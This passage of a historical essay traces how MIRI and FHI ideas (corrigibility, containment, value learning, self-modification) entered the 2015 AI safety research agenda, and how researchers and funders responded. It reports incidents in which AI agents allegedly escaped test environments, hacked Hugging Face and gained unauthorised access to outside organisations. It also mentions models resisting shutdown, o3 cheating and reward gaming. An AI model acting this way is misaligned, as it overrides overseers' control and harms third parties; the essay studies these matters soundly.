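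The proof is correct, but "in every case" is a very demanding standard. Yampolskiy, commenting on an earlier version in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), notes that it covers only arbitrary programs. People can sometimes answer a question in a particular case even if it is undecidable in general. Alfonseca and colleagues compare the problem to finding the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. No procedure identifies it for every size. For machines with five internal states, the best known program writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. In 2021 nobody knew whether another could beat it, but an online collaboration proved in 2024 that none can. The difficulty rises steeply with size, which is why Alfonseca and colleagues are pessimistic about much larger programs.

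Alfonseca and colleagues write that people will have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but a controller can be designed to make one kind of error and not the other. It could block every program that it can't prove harmless. If its definition of harm is right, it will never let a harmful program through, though it will block many harmless ones. Another option is to limit the number of steps a program can run, which makes checking feasible, as in Nayebi's similar result about corrigibility.

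Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that a system restricted in these ways would still be useful. Engineers do prove that restricted programs are correct, for example in train scheduling, but a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs powerful sensors and takes the state of the world as its input. This doubt may be right, but it is a judgement about what useful systems require, and the theorem doesn't establish it. The agenda suggests designing a system and its container together, which is a way to look for restrictions that reduce its usefulness less.

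The title *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* also overstates what the paper proves. The first step of the two-step program is harmless because, as Alfonseca and colleagues put it, a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. The proof therefore assumes that isolation works, and rules out only a perfect test for when to end it. That is still a serious limit, since people need to end the isolation at least partly to get any benefit from the system.

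The limit applies equally to smartphone apps, which people run every day without any formal guarantee that they are safe. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this but question whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt depends on what such a system could do and what goals it might have, which computability theory does not address.

### Agents outside their test environments

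In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. The environments had failed as a safeguard during testing, which is the role that the survey recommended for containers. The agents were far from the superintelligence that Yampolskiy and Bostrom had in mind. The theorem doesn't explain the failures, because it concerns a perfect procedure for all programs, and these were particular programs in environments that engineers had designed for them.

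In September, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the European Commission was already examining an earlier incident, from May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report.

In October the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that over the summer an OpenAI agent left its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.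 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies, and some argue that an exemption for research covers this kind of testing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If they are right, the law has least force over systems still being tested, which most need containment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies as of 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

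## How the five problems passed from MIRI and FHI into the agenda

Of the five problems, MIRI contributed least to containment, which Russell and colleagues took from Yampolskiy and from Bostrom at FHI. MIRI contributed more to the other four, and its staff soon pointed this out. In the *February 2015 Newsletter*, Luke Muehlhauser (2015), then MIRI's executive director, told supporters that the open letter "cites several MIRI papers", although the citations are in the agenda attached to it. Soares, who succeeded him that June, wrote in MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* that MIRI had compiled its own technical agenda to prepare for the Puerto Rico conference, and that Russell and colleagues had cited it "extensively".

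### People and drafts

Dewey was the most direct link to FHI, where he held a research fellowship on machine superintelligence. In December 2015 the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) posted an entry on its website that reads "Organizer / technical agenda author", followed by the name of the conference and a link to the agenda. The entry includes no name, but it probably refers to Dewey, the only one of the three authors who worked there. The Oxford Martin School, which FHI was part of, lists the January version by Russell and colleagues under Dewey's name alone.

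Nobody from MIRI was an author. In the magazine version, Russell and colleagues thank 18 people by name for feedback, including Muehlhauser. Most of the others, such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, worked at universities or in industry.

Two details in the January version suggest closer contact with MIRI than this. Russell and colleagues record that they consulted one cited website on 27 November 2014, about five weeks before the conference, so they were collecting sources while MIRI was finishing its own agenda. They also cite Soares's value-learning report, with its web address, although the January version is dated six days before MIRI announced the report. The report may already have been online, but more likely someone at MIRI had shown them a draft.

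FLI acknowledges more help in the introduction to the companion survey, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. It thanks Soares and MIRI for their technical agenda, Muehlhauser for a list of possible strategic research projects, and the MIRIxOxford workshop, whose participants had analysed and expanded on MIRI's agenda. It also thanks Yudkowsky and FHI's Anders Sandberg, among others, for feedback. These sources may help explain why ontological crises appear by name only in the survey, since anyone going through MIRI's agenda would have come to "ontology identification" and a reference to de Blanc.

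MIRI and FHI overlapped as sources, so it makes little sense to credit several of the ideas to only one of them. Armstrong worked at FHI and was also a MIRI research associate. He wrote *Corrigibility* with three MIRI researchers, who took the idea of utility indifference from his earlier FHI report. His paper on value selection builds on work by Dewey and Bostrom, and MIRI's agenda cites it.

### Counting the references

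In May 2015 a regular contributor announced that they were leaving LessWrong, a forum popular with MIRI's supporters, because its members relied too much on thought experiments. The farewell post, *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, recommended FLI as the only organisation working on AI risk that was doing "meaningful evidence-based research", and explicitly excluded MIRI. One reader replied that FLI agreed with MIRI much more than this implied, and went through the 95 references in the January version of the agenda to show it. The reader counted 19 of them (20%) as on MIRI's side: six MIRI technical reports, five works by MIRI's staff or research associates, and eight by other people whose premises were compatible with MIRI's.

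Compatibility is too loose a test of influence. Two of the eight are Good's essay of 1965 and Vinge's of 1993, which are both older than MIRI. A stricter count goes by who wrote or issued each work, whatever its premises. It also makes sense to look at the long-term half separately, because the short-term half contains no references to MIRI or FHI at all. In the long-term half of the magazine version, Russell and colleagues cite 38 different works:

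| Who wrote or issued it | Works | Of these, on the LessWrong reader's list |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (technical reports) | 6 | 6 |
| MIRI researchers (other papers) | 2 | 2 |
| Bostrom, at FHI | 2 | 2 |
| Bill Hibbard | 3 | 3 |
| Daniel Hintze | 1 | 0 |
| Yampolskiy | 1 | 0 |
| Russell or Tegmark | 4 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 19 | 5 |

MIRI's researchers wrote 8 of the 38 works (21%), and Bostrom's two bring the combined share of MIRI and FHI to 26%. The same ten works make up only 12% of the magazine's full list of 86 references. The magazine's list is nine references shorter than the January one, but none of the nine was by MIRI or FHI.

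Four works are hard to assign to a single institution. The November 2015 edition of Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists the University of Wisconsin–Madison as his first affiliation and MIRI as his second. Hintze wrote his honours thesis at Arizona State University, but Soares and Fallenstein list it as a MIRI publication. If all four count as MIRI's, the combined share rises to 37%.

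The range of topics is better evidence of influence than the percentages are. MIRI's agenda has six topics: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection, error tolerance (which includes corrigibility) and value specification. Russell and colleagues cite a MIRI paper on each, so they must have gone through the agenda systematically. That doesn't mean they agreed with it, because they may have cited the papers only to show where the problems come from.

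### Five different routes

The five problems did not all take the same path into the agenda, and Russell and colleagues were not equally hopeful about them.

| Problem | Heading in the agenda | Main source | Institution | Agenda's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Control | Soares and colleagues | MIRI and FHI | Work "appears tractable and useful" |
| Self-modifying agents | Verification | Fallenstein and Soares; Weaver | MIRI; Weaver was a university mathematician | "Not yet clear" whether anyone can overcome the problem |
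| Value learning | Validity | Ng and Russell; Soares; Bostrom | Berkeley; MIRI; FHI | Inverse reinforcement learning "may offer a viable approach" |
| Ontological crises | None; validity in the survey | De Blanc, whom the agenda does not cite | MIRI, under its earlier name | Never named |
| Containment | Security | Yampolskiy; Bostrom | University of Louisville; FHI | Containers "may be useful"; the topic "warrants investigation" |

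Only corrigibility and self-modification reached the agenda mainly through MIRI. For value learning, Russell and colleagues cite MIRI on why values are hard to write down, but Russell's own papers on what to do about it. They don't cite Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, even though Dewey co-wrote the agenda. *Superintelligence 21*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes Dewey's paper as the main work on value learning in AI safety. Without that citation, someone who knew the subject only from the agenda would think value learning was a branch of established machine learning with a new application.

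The problems also differed in how far their mathematics had advanced. Self-modification was the most developed, with an impossibility result and several partial workarounds. Value learning had working methods but no way to choose among the rewards that fit a person's behaviour, and corrigibility had a formula that failed some of its requirements. Ontological crises had a single search procedure, and containment had a protocol but no theorem to support it.

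Russell and colleagues are most confident about corrigibility, which had hardly any results, and most doubtful about self-modification, which had the most. One explanation is that people had worked on self-modification long enough to know exactly where research on it gets stuck. If so, the hopeful wording about corrigibility partly reflects how new the problem was. MIRI's experience over the next year fits this explanation. When MIRI reviewed its work in 2015, Soares judged that it had made limited progress on error tolerance, less than he had expected, and more than he had expected on logical uncertainty and on how agents learn about a world that contains them.

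### What changed on the way

Soares and Fallenstein of MIRI write bluntly that "most goals would put the agent at odds with human interests" and give it incentives to deceive its operators. Russell and colleagues begin the corresponding passage with "It has been argued that" and say only that capable systems will "often" be subject to effects that make them harder to control, though a few lines later they discuss resistance to shutdown in their own voice. They leave out deception, and they warn that an agent may manipulate its reward signal but not that it may manipulate people. FLI restored both topics in the survey, with subsections on psychological containment and on detecting an intent to deceive.

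The word "corrigible" also lost some of its meaning. Soares and colleagues' definition covers honesty, maintaining safety measures and designing successors as well as shutdown. Russell and colleagues apply the word to any system that does not try to avoid being shut down, repurposed or altered, which includes devices as simple as a pocket calculator. This weaker definition makes the problem look easier, which may be another reason they call it tractable.

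Soares and Fallenstein call program verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but leave it out of their agenda because a lively research community already studies it. Russell and colleagues, by contrast, open their discussion of robust AI with it. They describe seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers have checked mathematically against a formal specification, and they want to build AI systems on similar foundations. In the long-term half of their agenda, self-modification comes second under verification, as "a related verification research topic".

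This follows from how MIRI chose its problems. In *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, a guest post on FLI's website, Soares (2015) says that MIRI works on problems that are uncrowded, that people can make progress on today, and that they cannot safely leave to future AI systems. A system with human-level abilities would have reasons to improve its own eyesight, for example, but might never have a reason to correct its preferences if they were wrong. Russell and colleagues apply none of these criteria. They were trying to interest a whole field, whereas MIRI was explaining how a handful of people would spend their time, so the two groups may not have disagreed about what was important.

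They probably did disagree about method. Soares and Fallenstein argue that even extensive testing is not enough without a formal understanding of why a system should work, and that this understanding has to come first. Their model is computer chess, which Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 was impossible because a player's next move does not necessarily follow from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching all possible continuations. No computer could carry out the full search, but his description made clear what practical programs were approximating. MIRI wanted a similar solution for intelligent agents, even if it needed unlimited computing power.

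Russell and colleagues welcome theory but also ask for experiments. They suggest building simple systems that show the worrying subgoals, and creating secure test beds for AI "at a variety of capability levels". The contributor who left LessWrong had wanted much the same, including experimental data on which kinds of containment work.

In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. Russell and colleagues quote this prediction to explain why engineers are interested in strong guarantees. Soares and Fallenstein also quote it, at the end of MIRI's agenda, but then ask what happens if society *fails* to reject unsafe systems.

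### Two topics reduced to clauses

Decision theory and logical uncertainty each have a section in MIRI's agenda, but in the 2015 agenda they share one sentence with two other topics. An example of how much Russell and colleagues compressed is a paper by Patrick LaVictoire, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and others, which they cite there without comment.

LaVictoire and his co-authors study a one-off prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz had shown that such programs can cooperate if each first checks that the other's text is identical to its own. This is fragile, because a single extra space would end the cooperation. LaVictoire and his co-authors consider a program that cooperates if it can *prove* that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose two such programs meet, and let A and B stand for "the first cooperates" and "the second cooperates".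 With □ meaning "is provable", as before, the programs' code guarantees that

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A

If "A and B" is provable, then so are A and B separately, and both programs cooperate. In other words, □(A and B) → (A and B). This implication is itself provable from the code, so "A and B" is provable by Löb's theorem, the same theorem that stops an agent from approving its successor. The programs therefore cooperate, and they can do so even if they are written in different languages. A program that always defects gains nothing, because no sound proof system contains a proof that it will cooperate.

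Russell and colleagues cite this paper next to Tennenholtz's, as work on how an AI system should take account of correlations between its behaviour and that of others. The same sentence first cites research by Horvitz and Russell on reasoning with limited computing power, then several papers by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and his co-authors. Among these citations, MIRI's question looks like the next step in an existing line of research, which in this case it was. The sentence omits MIRI's reason for studying it. Soares and Fallenstein believe that existing methods of reasoning about "what would happen if" are good enough for building a superintelligent system, but that such a system could systematically act in undesirable ways even if its goals were right.

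Russell's work gained the prominence that these topics lost. Soares and Fallenstein call inverse reinforcement learning "a good start" that leaves many questions unanswered, and they give more space to learning values from labelled examples. Russell and colleagues make inverse reinforcement learning their leading example and do not mention labelled examples or the risk that a system trained on them might produce smiling puppets. Russell's group later developed inverse reinforcement learning into assistance games.

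### A common model of the agent

MIRI's problems could move into a mainstream document fairly easily because both sides thought of intelligent machines in the same way. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an earlier MIRI paper, describes an advanced AI whose goals are "realized by a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs". The paper takes this idea from Dewey and Hibbard, and sets aside ordinary reinforcement learners because they might take control of their own reward. Russell and colleagues drew on the previous twenty years of AI research, in which an intelligent agent is one that makes good decisions by "statistical and economic notions of rationality". Expected-utility maximisation is the standard way to make that precise, so neither side had to persuade the other to accept a new formalism.

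Most of the five problems are ways for such a maximiser to go wrong. Its utility function may be mistaken or refer to things that do not exist, and the maximiser has a reason to protect that function from correction and pass it on to its successors. Containment depends least on modelling the system as a maximiser, since a container is useful against any program that might do damage, even one without goals.

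Russell and colleagues want a theory that also covers "satisficing" agents, which accept any result that is good enough, and systems that the standard model describes badly, such as theorem provers and "powerful prediction systems". This now looks far-sighted, because language models start out as prediction systems and only partly resemble maximisers after further training. In the shutdown tests, some continued their task despite an order to stop, as the standard model predicts, but a change of wording, which would not stop a committed maximiser, was often enough to make them comply.

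### Adopted or absorbed

The agenda arguably adopted MIRI's programme. Russell and colleagues cite a MIRI paper for each of MIRI's six topics, apparently saw at least one before its release, and accept that a capable system would resist being changed. The LessWrong reader went further and concluded that FLI agreed with MIRI. The farewell post's writer did not dispute this, but replied that FLI's willingness to fund practical research was what mattered, whatever FLI believed.

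The text better supports the view that Russell and colleagues absorbed MIRI's problems into ordinary computer science. They took over MIRI's questions without its reasons for preferring them, its insistence on theory first or its starkest claims about what happens otherwise. They do not mention MIRI by name until the end of the long-term half, where they suggest that research could "extend or critique" the approaches it had begun. They probably would not have invited criticism of a programme they had adopted.

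FLI's grants also show that MIRI's approach was a small part of what the agenda led to. MIRI received $299,310 in the first round, less than 5% of the total, and $49,310 of that was for AI Impacts, a forecasting project. Its researchers were also to collaborate on two projects based elsewhere. Owain Evans at FHI received $227,212 to develop ways of learning people's preferences despite their irrationality, and Ramana Kumar at Cambridge received $36,750 to study self-reference in a theorem prover. Including these two, projects involving MIRI received less than a tenth of the money. The amounts depend on what each group applied for, so they are weak evidence about FLI's opinion of MIRI.

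### MIRI and FHI since 2015

The influence was soon mutual. In 2016 MIRI announced that it would put about half of its research effort into a second agenda, led by Jessica Taylor, which assumes that highly capable systems will be broadly similar to present-day machine learning. This shifted MIRI's priorities towards error tolerance and value specification, the parts of its programme closest to Russell's interests. Vingean reflection became a lower priority, partly because MIRI had seen no major theoretical breakthrough in that area for more than three years. Soares also welcomed recent work on value learning and corrigibility by Russell and his students, some of it under a joint grant with MIRI.

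Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that August despite "strong reservations about the technical research we reviewed", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*.

In 2018 MIRI revealed that it had begun a new line of research and would keep most of the results private. Two years later, Soares and Yudkowsky concluded that this work had largely failed. MIRI has since turned mainly to policy and public communication. It had argued in 2014 for starting technical work early, but now thinks there is too little time to finish it. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

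FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which was responsible for it, had stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and had decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

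## What publication in AI Magazine meant

MIRI and FHI supplied many of the agenda's problems, but most AI researchers did not read their reports. *AI Magazine* reaches far more researchers. It is the official quarterly of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the largest professional society in the field. According to its *About the Journal*, all AAAI members receive it and most research libraries subscribe. The agenda appeared there on 31 December 2015, eleven months after the January version.

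### What a place in the magazine confers

The magazine has never been the main outlet for new results. Thompson explained in its first editorial, *Welcome to AI Magazine*, that journals and conference proceedings already reported technical developments. The magazine would instead publish surveys and explanatory articles for people outside each specialty. It still asks contributors to keep technical content to a minimum.

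AI Magazine uses reviewers. David Leake, its editor from 1999 to 2016, thanks them in his farewell editorial, *After Seventeen Years and 70 Issues* (Leake, 2016). He also repeats a description of the magazine as the "journal of record" for AI. In *Expository AI Applications*, his successor, Goel (2017), thanks contributors for going through a second round of reviewing to make their articles more explanatory. So someone besides the editor probably read the agenda before it was printed. But the magazine's description of itself covers copyediting and reference formatting and doesn't describe a peer review process.

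The agenda also contains no experiments or proofs, so reviewers could check little beyond whether it was clear and worth the members' time. Even a simple slip went uncorrected. In the long-term half, Russell and colleagues refer to guarantees for machine learning that they had "highlighted for short-term validity research", but in both versions they discuss these guarantees under verification.

Publication also did not mean that AAAI agreed with the agenda. In *Who Speaks for AI?*, a collection of short essays from December 2015 (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), AAAI's leaders were still debating whether a scientific society should take positions at all. Russell argued that it sometimes should. Barbara Grosz of Harvard thought it irresponsible to present an opinion as the society's when only some members hold it. Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, wanted *AI Magazine* to print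 articles that "fairly present the full range of positions" on contentious issues.

The agenda filled pages 105 to 114 of *AI Magazine*, Vol. 36 No. 4 (2015), an issue mostly about technology that supports human abilities, such as exoskeletons and tutoring systems. The contents page lists it as an ordinary article. The open letter appears on pages 3 and 4 as a letter to the editor, with a pointer to page 105. According to an editor's note, nearly 7,000 people had signed it, "including many AAAI Fellows".

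Those signatures are weaker evidence of support for the five problems than they seem. The letter that Russell and colleagues signed recommends research on making AI robust and beneficial, and describes the agenda as a source of examples. The letter does not mention superintelligence, shutdown or self-modification, so someone could sign it out of concern about self-driving cars and have no opinion on corrigibility.

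### Edits to the long-term half

Most of the changes since January match the house style in AI Magazine's *Submissions* guidelines, though these were written some years after the issue. A few affect the meaning.

| January version | Magazine version | House style? |
|---|---|---|
| "via Gödel's incompleteness" | "through Gödel's incompleteness" | Yes, it avoids Latin terms |
| Quotation marks around "aligning", "containers" and "domestic" | No quotation marks | Yes, it removes scare quotes |
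| Refers to section 2.3.3 by number | Refers to the section in words | Yes, it doesn't number sections |
| Footnote quotes Rutherford at length | No footnote; the text adds Szilard's discovery within 24 hours | Only the loss of the footnote |
| Cites a website on probabilistic numerics | No citation | Probably; it keeps general web pages out of reference lists |
| Law assumes flexible, case-by-case application | Adds that the humans applying it presumably have values machines may lack | No |
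| Observed actor is "assumed to be a reinforcement learner itself" | Observed actor is "rational or nearly rational" | No |
| AI should remain "aligned with human interests" | Phrase gone; new reply to the label "anti-AI" | No |

The change to inverse reinforcement learning corrects a mistake. A reinforcement learner is still finding out by trial and error what brings reward, whereas Ng and Russell's method assumes that the observed person already acts well by their own standards. For example, a learner driver who keeps stalling at traffic lights is a reinforcement learner, and a machine that treated this behaviour as optimal would infer that the driver likes to stall. Russell was well placed to notice the error because he had helped propose the method.

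The phrase "aligned with human interests" probably disappeared because Russell and colleagues replaced the whole sentence that contained it. They are unlikely to have cut it to distance themselves from MIRI, whose own agenda was titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. They still write about aligning the values of powerful systems with human values, and still cite MIRI's agenda when they do.

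The January text ended with a summary for people who were already interested. The AI Magazine version has a new ending, written for AI researchers who might suspect the agenda of being hostile to their work. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write that people have called their agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", and that they "vigorously contest" this. They say AI researchers have a duty to ensure that the technology's impact is beneficial. They don't name their critics, but the charge was common at the time. A few weeks after the issue appeared, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI.

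### The 2008–09 panel and the Stanford study

Russell and colleagues also answer that suspicion by quoting their profession. Near the end of the paper's long-term half, they quote at length from an AAAI panel and from the plan for a Stanford study.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up the panel in 2008, when he was AAAI's president, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009) explain in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that they chose the place partly for its symbolism. But they thought the situations very different, because the biologists had faced an urgent problem, while AI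 was making "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

Russell and colleagues quote the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research, but replace the words between them with an ellipsis. In the omitted words, the panel is also sceptical about a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Leaving out the scepticism about loss of control matters because the quotation is in the agenda's section on control. Russell and colleagues also omit the panel's suggestion that scientists tell the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were and direct attention to shorter-term challenges.

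By the time of the agenda, Selman, one of the panel's chairs, had noticed a change in AI researchers' views. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides on FLI's website, he recalls that the panel saw no great urgency and found the warnings, which came from outside AI, "too alarmist". Five years later, he writes, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He attributes this mainly to machine perception finally starting to work.

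The Stanford study grew out of the panel. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a programme that would report on AI and society every five years for a century. Loss of control is one of its 18 suggested topics. Horvitz writes that "some have speculated" about dangerous superintelligence, and that anxieties about it need attention "even if they are unwarranted", since a study could relieve them by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible. The agenda quotes his questions about how such outcomes might arise but not this reason for asking them. The study's first report, in 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind.

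These quotations mattered because the agenda's other sources on superintelligence were mainly philosophers and MIRI. An AI researcher could dismiss those sources as outsiders, but could not dismiss a panel of eminent colleagues that way. The panel's scepticism even helped, because it showed that someone could think an intelligence explosion unlikely and still favour some research on the subject.

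The support is narrower than it looks. The panel as a whole wanted better verification, which fits the agenda's work on self-modifying systems only loosely. "Some panelists" also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The quoted passage contains nothing about learning values, accepting shutdown or building containers. The two quotations are also not independent, because Horvitz started both projects. He also gave feedback on the agenda and was the third person to sign the open letter.

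The technical work had also appeared at AAAI workshops before *AI Magazine* published the agenda. The January 2015 workshop on AI and ethics in Austin included the *Corrigibility* paper, Tegmark's paper with the example of the souls, and one by Hibbard on agents that corrupt the source of their own rewards. A 2014 workshop had accepted the paper by LaVictoire and others on cooperation between programs. Workshops are much easier to get into than AAAI's main conference, but corrigibility still appeared in an official AAAI publication most of a year before the agenda did.

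### What AI researchers made of it

In August 2015, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, considered what the open letter showed about opinion in the field. Its overview notes that mainstream computer scientists had paid little attention to the risks of advanced AI before the letter. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the signatories meant to support research on loss of control. It thought their support would be a reason to take the problem more seriously. But if they had signed without meaning to support this research and without adding a disclaimer, it thought that showed a lack of engagement, which was itself a reason to invest in preparation.

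The second half of this argument is weak, because experts who don't engage with a danger might have overlooked it, or might have considered it briefly and found it implausible. Open Philanthropy had better grounds for its view in the arguments themselves.

Dietterich and Horvitz were the second and third to sign, but their later writing shows how far a signature could be from agreement. About two weeks after signing, they published a guest post on a computing research blog (Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*) that placed AI doomsday scenarios closer to science fiction than to science. That October, they wrote in the field's main professional magazine (Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*) that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control, even if they consider the risks "very small and far in the future".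 Dietterich and Horvitz consider work on near-term risks, such as software bugs and cyberattacks, more important.

Dietterich and Horvitz object that an intelligence explosion conflicts with what computer scientists know about the limits of algorithms. Suppose each extra step of planning doubles the amount of calculation. A machine that makes itself a thousand times faster can then plan only about ten steps further ahead, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Improvements of this kind would bring diminishing returns. This is a good argument against assuming that faster hardware leads to boundless intelligence, but it does not show that the limit is anywhere near human ability. A system could also improve by finding shortcuts that avoid most of the calculation, and Dietterich and Horvitz allow that self-design could bring "significant jumps in competencies".

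They also accept more of the agenda than their tone suggests. One of their near-term risks is the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", a system that carries out an instruction too literally. A self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 mph. They think that an AI system should work out what people intend, ask when it is unsure and always be open to feedback. This is the problem behind value learning and part of the problem of corrigibility, but it doesn't depend on superintelligence. They describe many of the dystopian scenarios as variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem.

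Other researchers were more dismissive. Andrew Ng, who had been on the 2008–09 panel, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that AI researchers were, in effect, already planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng meant that the problem was distant, but Russell was right that people were trying to bring it closer, since several companies openly aimed to build better-than-human AI.

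Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, questioned how hard the problem was. In a review of Bostrom's book, he suggested choosing admirable people who have died and telling the AI not to do anything they would have seriously disapproved of, which a superintelligent system could work out from their biographies. MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied that the hard part is getting a system to care about the instruction. Language models can now predict much of what such people would have disapproved of, but o3's cheating supports Bensinger's point.

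Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales is harder to classify. He signed the open letter and edited the proceedings of the workshop where *Corrigibility* appeared, but he later wrote *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, which *AI Magazine* printed in 2017. One of his arguments is that self-improvement may bring diminishing returns. If a first rewrite adds 10% to a system's ability, a second adds 5%, a third 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20%. Such a limit would rule out an intelligence explosion, but not the problems of shutting a system down or giving it mistaken goals, which also arise in systems that never improve themselves.

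The best evidence about ordinary researchers' views comes from a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They presented Russell's argument that a very capable system with slightly wrong goals could be dangerous. About 70% of respondents thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. The majority view on each question matched that of Dietterich and Horvitz, who thought the problem was real but could wait.

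Specialists who looked closely at MIRI's answers were often unimpressed. For its 2016 grant decision, Open Philanthropy asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to review several of MIRI's papers. It concluded that the work was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still made a grant, partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the field. In 2017 it made a much larger one, $3.75 million over three years, after a respected machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of the paper on logical induction. That review mainly addressed the earlier reviewers' doubts about the quality of MIRI's results, rather than their doubts about whether the results were relevant to the safety of real systems.

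### FLI's grants by problem

Funding is a more concrete sign of acceptance than opinions. FLI announced the winners of its first grant competition on 1 July 2015. The table sorts the grants by main subject, which involves some judgement.

| Problem | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning | Russell, on value alignment ($342,727); Evans, on inferring preferences from irrational behaviour ($227,212) | $569,939 |
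| Self-modifying agents | Bas Steunebrink, on teaching and testing self-improving systems ($196,650); Kumar, on self-reference in a theorem prover ($36,750) | $233,400 |
| Corrigibility | None directly; the closest is Christiano's, on human oversight | $50,000 |
| Ontological crises | None directly; the closest is Kaj Sotala's, on human-like concepts | $20,000 |
| Containment | None | $0 |
| Several of these | MIRI, for its technical agenda | $250,000 |

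These grants total about $1.1 million, or 17% of the $6.5 million that FLI awarded. Counting projects on machine ethics would raise the share for value learning. The largest single grant, $1.5 million, went to a centre for AI policy under Bostrom. Much of the rest paid for research on the short-term half of the agenda, such as verification, explanation and the effects of AI on work.

Containment received no funding, although it has a full paragraph in the agenda, and corrigibility received very little, although Russell and colleagues call it tractable. FLI could fund only what people proposed, so the gaps may reflect a lack of applicants. The competition did attract established researchers, including five members of the 2008–09 panel (Dietterich, Selman, Manuela Veloso, David Parkes and Michael Wellman). Their grants were mostly for nearer-term problems, such as Dietterich's project on detecting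 anomalies and explaining a system's decisions.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a rival list that became much better known among machine-learning researchers. It covers accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that designers did not intend. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to clean faster, or cover its camera so that it sees no mess. Its five problems are avoiding side effects, preventing systems from gaming their rewards, supervising systems when human attention is scarce, exploring safely, and coping with situations unlike those in training.

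Amodei and colleagues cite the 2015 agenda among earlier calls for work on safety, and say it covers several other topics and discusses accidents more briefly. They distinguish their approach more sharply from MIRI's, which they consider more philosophical and not much concerned with modern machine learning. They also argue that researchers can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which tend to make discussion speculative and imprecise.

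The two lists overlap most on validity. Russell and colleagues were referring to reward gaming when they compared reinforcement learning to Goodhart's law, and scarce supervision is a practical version of the problem of teaching values. But *Concrete Problems* has no counterpart to the Löbian obstacle and does not treat shutdown or containment as a main problem. It offers experiments that a graduate student could start with existing software, which the long-term half of the agenda rarely does.

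FLI soon combined the two approaches. For a conference in January 2017, Richard Mallah, who had helped with the original agenda, compiled a much longer map of the field (Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017)). He credits the 2015 agenda, both of MIRI's agendas and *Concrete Problems* as his main sources. The map includes all five long-term problems. It lists ontological crises under MIRI's name for them, "ontology identification", and self-modification twice, under foundations and under verification.

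### Did publication make the problems respectable?

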